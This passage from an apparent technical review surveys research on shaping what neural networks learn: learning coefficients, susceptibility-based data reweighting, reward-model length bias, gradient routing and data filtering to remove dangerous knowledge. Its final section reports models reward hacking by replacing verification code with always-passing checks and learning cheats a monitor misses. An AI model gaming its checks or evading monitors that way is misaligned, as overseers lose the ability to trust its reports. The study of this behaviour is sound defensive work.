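| x² + y² | 0.0314 | 0.0157 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100x² + 100y² | 0.000314 | 0.000157 | 0.50 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0.371 | 0.262 | 0.71 | ½ |
| x², with y unused (between −1 and 1) | 0.400 | 0.283 | 0.71 | ½ |

The second loss is 100 times as steep as the first but has the same coefficient, λ. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking of λ as the width of a valley. It is closer to a count of the parameters a solution uses. A parameter with a quadratic effect on the loss contributes ½, one with only a fourth-power effect contributes ¼, and an unused one contributes nothing.

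The coefficient matters because of how Bayesian inference treats competing solutions. Instead of picking one setting of the parameters, it gives every setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of training samples and L is the average loss. This distribution is the posterior. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n has almost no probability left. The total probability near a solution therefore depends on the volume of settings within about 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to n^−λ:

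probability near w* ∝ exp(−nL(w*)) × n^−λ

Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower coefficient λ. With 10,000 samples, for example, the posterior gives a solution with λ = 5 about 10,000 times as much probability as one with λ = 6, ignoring the constants.

A more constrained solution can still have a higher posterior probability if it predicts better. If the solution with λ = 6 had a loss lower by 0.01, it would become more probable than the other once 0.01n exceeded log n, at about 650 samples. As the amount of data grows, the posterior can therefore jump from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complicated one.

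Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead sample settings near w* with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps, adds random noise to each, and pulls the parameters back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the data constrain the sampling. For the first loss in the table with nβ = 100, the samples would have an average excess loss of 0.01, which gives the correct value of 1.

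### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. The estimate plateaued several times, and they used these plateaus to divide the 50,000 training steps into stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
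| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before their attention patterns showed anything unusual. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

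A second model learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. Late in training, its coefficient fell markedly and many of its layer normalisation weights went to zero. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer who tested only typical inputs would not have seen it get worse.

The coefficient is useful here because researchers can compute it without already knowing the mechanism, unlike the progress measures for modular addition. It shows that something has changed, but finding out what changed takes separate work.

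Hoogland and colleagues found that the stages and the changes in the model roughly coincide. They did not show that a change in the coefficient causes a change in the mechanism, and they do not claim that other models go through the same stages. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, but they applied the estimate throughout training. The theory also does not fully explain why the coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, since its standard account of jumps between stages involves a rising coefficient.

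### Measuring the response to a change in the data

The local learning coefficient describes a solution for a given set of training data. To steer a model with data, a developer also needs to know how such quantities change with the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this for language models, called the susceptibility. They describe one version as a kind of rate of change of the local learning coefficient.

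The calculation starts with an observable φ, any quantity that depends on the parameters. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues freeze all other parameters at their trained values and let φ be the rise in loss as the head's own parameters vary. The average of φ over the posterior then reflects how tightly the loss constrains that head.

Now suppose the training data shift slightly towards one sample x, by a fraction h. The average loss at each setting w changes by h(ℓ_x(w) − L(w)), where ℓ_x is the loss on x. This multiplies the posterior probability of w by exp(−nβh(ℓ_x(w) − L(w))), apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1. Settings with an above-average value of ℓ_x − L lose probability to the others. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Per unit of h, and after division by nβ, the response is

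χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L)

Suppose four sampled settings have φ equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and ℓ_x − L equal to −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their covariance is 0.25, so χ_x = −0.25, and giving x more weight would lower φ. Researchers can reuse the same sampled settings for every training sample, without retraining the model or inverting the Hessian as ordinary influence functions require, but they must compute the loss of every training sample at every sampled setting.

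The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it means a magnet's response to a weak magnetic field. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) uses a simulated magnet to show why such responses can reveal hidden structure. Elliott and Murfet divided a 20 × 20 grid of tiny magnets with a wall that had one gap, then measured how one magnet on the left fluctuated together with each half of the grid. At a moderate temperature, its covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Someone who could not see the grid could have inferred the wall from these numbers. Near the temperature at which the whole grid becomes magnetised, the ratio fell towards 1, so even in this simple system, whether the structure is visible depends on the sampling temperature.

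### Solving for the weights

With several observables and many training samples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, which has a row for each observable and a column for each sample. Apart from a constant factor, a small change dh in the data changes the observables by

dμ = χ dh

Patterning reverses this. A developer chooses dμ and solves for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. If many changes in the data would produce the target, χ⁺ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If none would, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

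Take two heads, A and B, and two kinds of data, repeated phrases and word endings:

| | Repeated phrases | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Response of head A | 3 | 1 |
| Response of head B | 1 | 2 |

The aim is to raise A's observable by 1 and leave B's unchanged, so dμ = (1, 0). For this matrix, the pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse:

3h₁ + h₂ = 1 and h₁ + 2h₂ = 0, so h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = −0.2

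The developer should give repeated phrases more weight and word endings less. Increasing the weight of repeated phrases alone by a third would also raise A by 1, but it would raise B by a third. Reducing the weight of word endings cancels that increase in B.

The inversion is sensitive to measurement error when two observables respond almost identically. If B's row were (3, 1.1), the solution would be h₁ = 3.67 and h₂ = −10. Measuring 1.05 instead of 1.1 would change the solution to 7 and −20. A good estimate of χ can therefore give a bad estimate of its pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation, a standard remedy, limits such extreme solutions but hits the target less exactly.

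### Strengthening and suppressing induction

*Patterning* first applies the method to the induction circuit, using the 3-million-parameter architecture from Hoogland and colleagues' study. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in the training text has 16 susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet used principal component analysis to find the main ways these vary together. The first component accounted for 95.8% of the variance and the second for 2.2%. Earlier work had linked the second component to the induction circuit, and tokens that completed a phrase from earlier in the context had strongly negative values on it.

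The researchers took a change along this component as their target. For this target, the pseudo-inverse solution is to reweight tokens according to their values on the same component. The researchers used a rough version of this, multiplying the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 for tokens with values below −2, keeping a weight of 1 for tokens with values above 0, and using intermediate weights for those in between. They trained four models with each setting.

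With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with ordinary data weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. In Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments, extra samples made the heads form sooner but did not increase their final strength. This difference may be because Wang and Murfet changed the data weights for the whole run.

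Besides affecting induction, the intervention changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets in the run examined with a weight of 0. All three altered settings gave a higher loss on the original text than ordinary training did, and a weight of 0 gave the highest. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a model without induction heads predicts repeated text badly. But the target also included more than induction, because the second component contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model, and repeated phrases with word endings in the data.

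Şahin and colleagues also weakened induction with a simpler rule that requires only the text, leaving completions of repeated bigrams out of the loss. Wang and Murfet report no comparison with such a rule, so their experiment shows that susceptibilities can be used to find the relevant data, but not that they work better than a rule written by someone who already knows what an induction head does. Susceptibilities would be more valuable for a mechanism whose supporting data nobody can identify by reading.

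### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment comes closer to such a case. It uses models from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which learned to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets, such as "(()())", was correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit all the training data perfectly:

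- **Nested** accepts a string only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket and none remains open.
- **Equal-Count** accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets.

A model's accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned. Accuracy is 1 under Nested, which correctly rejects them all, and 0 under Equal-Count, which accepts them all.

Both rules have equal loss on the training data, so the theory implies that the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the coefficient of one rule relative to the other. They measured the susceptibility of 1,024 strings in 30 trained models and compared the three models closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

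Strings such as "(())))", which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, had unusually high susceptibility in the Nested models. Adding more of them should make Nested less favourable and push training towards Equal-Count. Strings such as "))()" had high susceptibility in the Equal-Count models, and adding more of those should favour Nested. In these strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running count has more closing than opening brackets for most of the string. The researchers wrote rules to generate additional strings of each type instead of applying the computed weights directly.

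They replaced about 18% of the training set with almost-nested strings in one version, and about a third of it with almost-equal strings in another. Both rules still classify every added string correctly. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | | |
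| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The researchers had predicted both this outcome and the change in the coefficient behind it. With more almost-equal strings, more models learned Nested. The researchers had intended this change to make Equal-Count less favourable, but it made Nested more favourable instead. They suggest that the change may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

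The effect was also much weaker in this direction. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how rare each kind of string is. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal by their definitions, so adding almost-nested strings changes the data more than adding almost-equal ones.

This experiment is an unusually clean example of using data to choose between mechanisms, because neither dataset contains an example on which the rules disagree. But the researchers identified the rules from the models' answers, without tracing the circuits that implement them. The evidence for the theory would also be stronger with a control in which the same share of the data consisted of strings that affect both coefficients equally. Without one, it is hard to know how easily other large changes to the data would shift the balance between the rules.

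### Correcting a reward model

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a model with 9 billion parameters. It was a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce answers with high scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for a pair is

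−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ maps the difference to a probability between 0 and 1. In open datasets of this kind, the preferred answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time, and reward models turn this modest imbalance into a strong preference for length.

RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, measures such biases. It presents each right and wrong answer in three styles: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A model that judged only content would do equally well on all three.

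Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on a preference dataset called Skywork and used the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons as their three observables. Their target was

dμ = (2, −1, −2)

which means a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on the other two. They then gave each of 74,508 training pairs the weight

ρ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)

with the strength α set to 250. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. For 5.3% of the pairs the weight was negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight without its minus sign.

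This swap multiplies the gradient by an extra factor of exp(r⁺ − r⁻) compared with a negative weight, so the two aren't equivalent. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2, the swap's gradient is about 7.4 times as large. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic.

They retrained the model with these weights, and later with a more detailed target of 15 observables. The table shows average accuracy over five seeds.

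| Test | Ordinary training | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so the bias towards elaborate answers clearly weakened. But the model did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, fell slightly.

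The effect also varied by subject. On chat prompts, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. On code, it hardly changed.

### The fall on safety prompts

The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" For these prompts, the right answer is a helpful reply and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons, where the helpful reply is also in the more elaborate style.

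Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of just 0.27, and 27.3% of them had negative weights, so the retrained model learned to prefer the refusal in those cases. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset that is part of Skywork.

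Differences in length explain roughly 60% of the reduction in weight for the refusal pairs. Other pairs with similarly large differences in length, but no rejected refusal, had an average weight of 0.56.

The researchers then reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. Accuracy on the Easy safety comparisons fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and accuracy on Hard comparisons overall rose by 14.6 points. This is good evidence that these pairs caused most of that drop, and that the correction for style did not depend on them.

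The fifteen-observable target avoids the problem without a manual reset. It covers Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons separately for chat, code, mathematics, prompts the model should refuse, and prompts it should answer. Within each subject, the target raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by the same amount, and leaves the Normal loss unchanged. Accuracy on the Easy safety comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. However, the method swapped the labels of 18.1% of the training pairs. Accuracy on the separate benchmark RewardBench 2 also fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target.

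### Other models and other methods

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three others, without computing new susceptibilities. These are the changes in accuracy with the three-observable target:

| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 points | +16.0 points | −3.2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
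| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked almost equally well across the Gemma family but had little effect on Llama, where the gain on Hard comparisons was less than twice its standard error. Their effect therefore depends on more than the data. The Llama model differs from the Gemma models in architecture, pretraining and learning rate, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

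To see whether a simpler method could achieve the same result, the researchers tested a rule that gives less weight to pairs with long preferred answers, scaled to match the spread of their own weights. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard comparisons but fell to 46.3% on Easy ones and to 64.6% on RewardBench 2. The patterning weights correlate only weakly with the difference in word count (r = −0.23), so they contain more than a rule about length. But the researchers tested the length rule in a single run at one strength, and a weaker version might do much better.

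SteerRM, which the researchers treat as the closest published alternative, needs no retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features that represent formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. The best result from its main version was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard comparisons and 1.6 overall, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy ones. The fifteen-observable target had almost the same effect, gaining 10.2 points on Hard comparisons and 1.7 overall and losing 5.6 on Easy ones. Another version of SteerRM, which finds its features using samples from RM-Bench, gained 13.2 points on Hard comparisons.

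These results come from different reward models, so they do not establish which method is better. Where the base models are more alike, neither method is consistently better. On models built from Gemma 2 2B, the transferred patterning weights gained 16.0 points on Hard comparisons, compared with 5.7 for SteerRM, but SteerRM lost far less on Easy ones. On models built from Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM gained 9.2 points and the transferred weights gained 2.8.

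More and better data can help far more than either. A Llama reward model of the same size, trained on Skywork's newer set of 40 million pairs, scores 97.6% on Easy comparisons and 93.5% on Hard ones. Collecting and checking that much data is expensive, whereas patterning works with an existing dataset.

### A benchmark as the target

The reward-model study used losses on sets of benchmark questions as its observables and did not target a circuit. The researchers did not identify any head or feature that favours long answers, before or after retraining. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) likewise uses only losses on datasets as observables. Mathematically, an observable can be any function of the parameters, so these losses qualify.

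Wang and colleagues argue that averaging a loss over the posterior captures more than a single model's loss, because the average depends on the shape of the loss around the trained parameters, which they think reflects how the model computes its answers. That may be true, but the retraining results measure only the model's preferences. A model that lost its length-detecting circuit could get the same scores as one that kept it and gained a second circuit to offset it. By the standard in the opening section, the results show a change in average behaviour but don't show control over which mechanism formed.

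The researchers also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result. They computed the weights from losses on its questions, chose among targets and strengths partly by their RM-Bench results, and then reported accuracy on the same benchmark, so some of the gain could be specific to those questions. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because its questions were not used to compute the weights. But the researchers also consulted it when they chose the target and strength, and accuracy on it fell under both targets. Results on a style-bias benchmark that they had not used for any of these choices would be much better evidence that the correction generalises.

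### From the posterior to a training run

Patterning calculates how a Bayesian posterior would respond to new data, but developers train networks with SGD, Adam or Muon. *Patterning* assumes that SGD tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and their own results add to that support, particularly the run with almost-nested strings.

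In the cycle-counting experiment, SGD and Muon reached different solutions from the same data. A posterior that depends only on the data, the architecture and the prior cannot explain that difference. Data weights that favour one mechanism under Adam may therefore need retesting under Muon.

Sampling adds another approximation. Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that the estimated susceptibilities approach the true ones as the data grow, if the samples come from the posterior. SGLD with a fixed step size does not guarantee this, and the proof does not cover the resulting error. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues drew 400 samples to represent the region around a solution with 9 billion parameters.

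The equation dμ = χ dh also holds only for tiny changes, and the actual changes were large. In the reward-model study, the strength of 250 corresponds to a requested change of about 2 in the loss on both Easy and Hard comparisons. Loss cannot fall below zero, so the retrained model could have lowered its Hard loss by 2 only if it had started above 2. A model that gave both answers in every pair equal scores would have a loss of 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that at this strength the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness there is an empirical finding. The unexpected result with almost-equal strings shows that even the direction can be wrong for an individual observable.

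The compute required is another obstacle. In the induction experiment, computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the small model. For the reward model, it took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target required another training run. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio of measurement compute to training compute to fall for larger models, because training compute grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure one checkpoint. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. Reusing weights within a model family, as in the Gemma experiments, already spreads the compute over several models.

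All these experiments also began with a model that had finished training. The researchers measured it, changed the data and trained again from the start of the stage they wanted to alter. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data during a single run, perhaps only in the short periods when a mechanism is forming. Lee and colleagues found that extra repetition works best just as the induction circuit begins to form, which suggests that brief adjustments could be enough, at least for that circuit.

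## Confining a capability to chosen parameters

Gradient routing controls which parameters each piece of data can change, whereas patterning controls only how much weight each piece gets. A developer labels the data behind some capability, such as virology, and blocks the gradients from that data everywhere except in a chosen region of the network. After training, the developer deletes that region, which should remove the capability. The developer doesn't have to search the trained model for the circuit, because they chose its location before it formed.

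### One update in a small network

Take a network with two hidden units, R for general use and F for the restricted subject. Each unit reads the input x with a weight p and writes to the output with a weight q:

y = p_R q_R x + p_F q_F x

Let x = 1 stand for a virology passage. The right output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − y)². All four weights start at 0.1, so y is 0.02 and the error is 0.98. Gradient descent changes each p by η × error × q, and each q by η × error × p. With η = 0.5, a routed update goes like this:

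1. The forward pass uses both units as usual.
2. The backward pass gives a change of 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.049 for every weight.
3. Because the passage has a virology label, a mask multiplies the changes by 0 for R and by 1 for F. F's weights rise to 0.149, and R's stay at 0.1.

After many such passages, F's weights might reach 0.8, which makes y = 0.65. Setting them to zero brings y back down to 0.01.

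If the labels miss a virology passage, no mask applies. The error is 0.35 by this time, so F's weights rise by 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.14 and R's by 0.0175. The region therefore takes up most of the learning from the unlabelled passage, an effect known as absorption. If the developer had discarded the labelled passages and trained R alone, the error would still be 0.99, and the same passage would have raised R's weights by about 0.05.

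### Absorption in language models

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and proposed absorption to explain why it works with incomplete labels. In one model, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but after training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

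The researchers then tried to remove the subject of forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland made up a fifth of the data. The researchers added neurons to some layers, routed learning from the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted them after training. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed the subject better than filtering out the labelled ones did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was harder to undo.

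An alternative design with separate expert modules failed unless every forest story had a label. Its forest module never ran on unlabelled stories, so it could not absorb anything from them. This is good evidence that absorption requires the region to be active on unlabelled text.

The same paper shows that deleting neurons can also harm a model's performance on unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal looked selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two biology examples, when the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

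### A region for biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter. The 2024 version blocked gradients as they passed back through activations, which also distorted the gradients of earlier layers and let labelled data change some shared weights. On labelled data, the 2025 version computes every gradient normally, then sets those for the general parameters to zero before the optimiser acts. On text confidently identified as general, it also switches off the region, so the rest of the network learns to work without that region.

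To measure the effect of missing labels, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. The parameters set aside for Spanish were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the Spanish parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other parameters. With filtering, all of it would have leaked, because a filter removes only labelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

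Gradient sizes partly support absorption as the explanation. Spanish text without a mask changed the region much more than English text did. But Spanish updated the general parameters only slightly less than English did, a difference that seems too small to explain such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The target was biology, and the labels came from an existing topic classifier. The table compares routing to two filters. The compute penalty is the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still reach the same loss.

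| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Fine-tuning that restored biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5% | 38% | 92 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 92 million tokens |

The filters have negative penalties because those models used the freed compute to train on more general text. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 6% penalty for routing. On biology, the penalty was 99% with routing and 95–96% with the filters. The effect of RMU, a standard method that tries to erase knowledge after training, lasted only 13 million tokens of fine-tuning.

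Routing removed the most biology, but its advantage over the simpler filter was smaller than in the Spanish experiment, and it did more damage to neighbouring subjects. The routed model also resisted fine-tuning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained filtered model that had the same general loss, both relearned biology in about the same number of steps.

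The strict mask also made the model bad at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. That defeats the purpose if a developer wants to give trusted users the full model. A larger region and looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, but also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%.

### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea of serving different users from one training run. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP to every layer for each restricted subject. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module and updated the shared parameters half the time. Each of the four modules can be switched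 on or off, so one run gives 16 possible models.

With full labels, GRAM came close to matching separately filtered models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had one run each. A simpler method, which trains a general model and then adds a small adapter for each subject, also came close. GRAM did better than the adapters when several subjects were switched on together, and when half the data had no labels. In the half-labelled test, GRAM performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering and adapters performed as well as one 85% of the way through.

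Sixty percent is still a lot of knowledge, although much of it is probably general language skill that helps with any text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says no production Claude model uses it.

### Leaving the data out

Filtering the training data is the natural standard of comparison, since a model can't store what it never read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test. It trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models mentioned in the opening section on 550 billion tokens each, and used a keyword list to flag documents related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the final stage of training, the stricter version removed about 9% of the data, while the milder version passed flagged documents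 to a classifier and removed about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid safeguards added after training.

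However, the filtered models could still read and use the facts they lacked, so they answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested withstood a supplied passage combined with fine-tuning.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder to label tokens, then trained a small classifier to do the same labelling with less compute. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no gradient from predicting them. This amounts to gradient routing in which the gradient from those predictions is sent to no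 parameters. The other version also replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

When both methods did the same damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering documents did. The benefit grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical loss of the placeholder version, and 1/30 to match that of the document-filtered version. Loss overstates the effect of a method that switches off training on exactly those tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two of the three tests, and their biology scores fell slightly.

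Undoing the placeholder version's removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Shilov and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both found that document filtering had a much larger advantage over methods applied after training. The studies removed different subjects and used different attacks, so there is no common scale yet for robustness to fine-tuning.

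Token filtering didn't make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After refusal training, the placeholder version refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused few others. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

### Confining reward hacking to an adapter

Filtering is less useful in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. If a reward has a loophole, the model may learn reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the developer did not intend. A monitor can flag some of these attempts, but penalising them teaches the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

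Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to choose which parameters change and leave the reward alone. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two equal sets of neurons to every MLP, a RETAIN adapter and a FORGET adapter. Training then treats attempts in three ways:

- An attempt that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
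- A flagged attempt updates only the FORGET adapter, with twice the usual gradient. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would get less total reinforcement, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.
- On separate "anchor" tasks without loopholes, only the RETAIN adapter is active and learns, which prepares it to work alone.

Adam's usual scaling would largely cancel the effect of this masking and doubling on update size, so Ward and colleagues base the scaling on the gradients before routing. After training, they delete the FORGET adapter.

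In the main test, Qwen3-8B was trained on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the program that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every always-passing check and nothing else.

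| Training | Rate of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Reward alone | Most attempts |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| Two adapters, no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT, FORGET adapter deleted | 1.6% |

A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalised model was honest. Before the FORGET adapter was deleted, the GRAFT model cheated with always-passing checks on up to 38% of attempts, so the adapter had learned to cheat. The final model also became better at the game. Its solve rate on a version without loopholes rose by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 19 according to an appendix table.

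Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half the prompts had a loophole. In six toy tasks, a 135-million-parameter model cheated less when trained with GRAFT than with any alternative, but it often did worse on the intended task than when trained with a penalty. Without anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six.

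Ward and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half the sessions contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those were labelled. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated. A model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30% of the time, and a model with both adapters but no routing cheated about 80% of the time. GRAFT also outperformed inoculation adapters, which learn the unwanted behaviour before the main training. Without the cheating prompt, however, the models from most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. These results come from a single run of each method.

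Absorption may not be the main reason that GRAFT works. In the arithmetic game, the model had already learned a cheat that earned full reward, so training put little pressure on it to learn the cheats the monitor missed. That can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the data were fixed. In that case, the FORGET adapter may have made the unlabelled cheating easy to predict, leaving less for either adapter to learn. Ward and colleagues looked in their toy tasks for the separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported, but did not clearly find it.

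### Where the boundary fails

Routing controls which parameters can learn from labelled data, but not which algorithm they learn. None of these studies traced a circuit inside a region or checked whether a second version had formed outside it. In the curriculum experiments described earlier, patching showed which components handled each task, but in the routing studies the best evidence against a second version is slow relearning. If the knowledge had survived elsewhere, the model should relearn it quickly.

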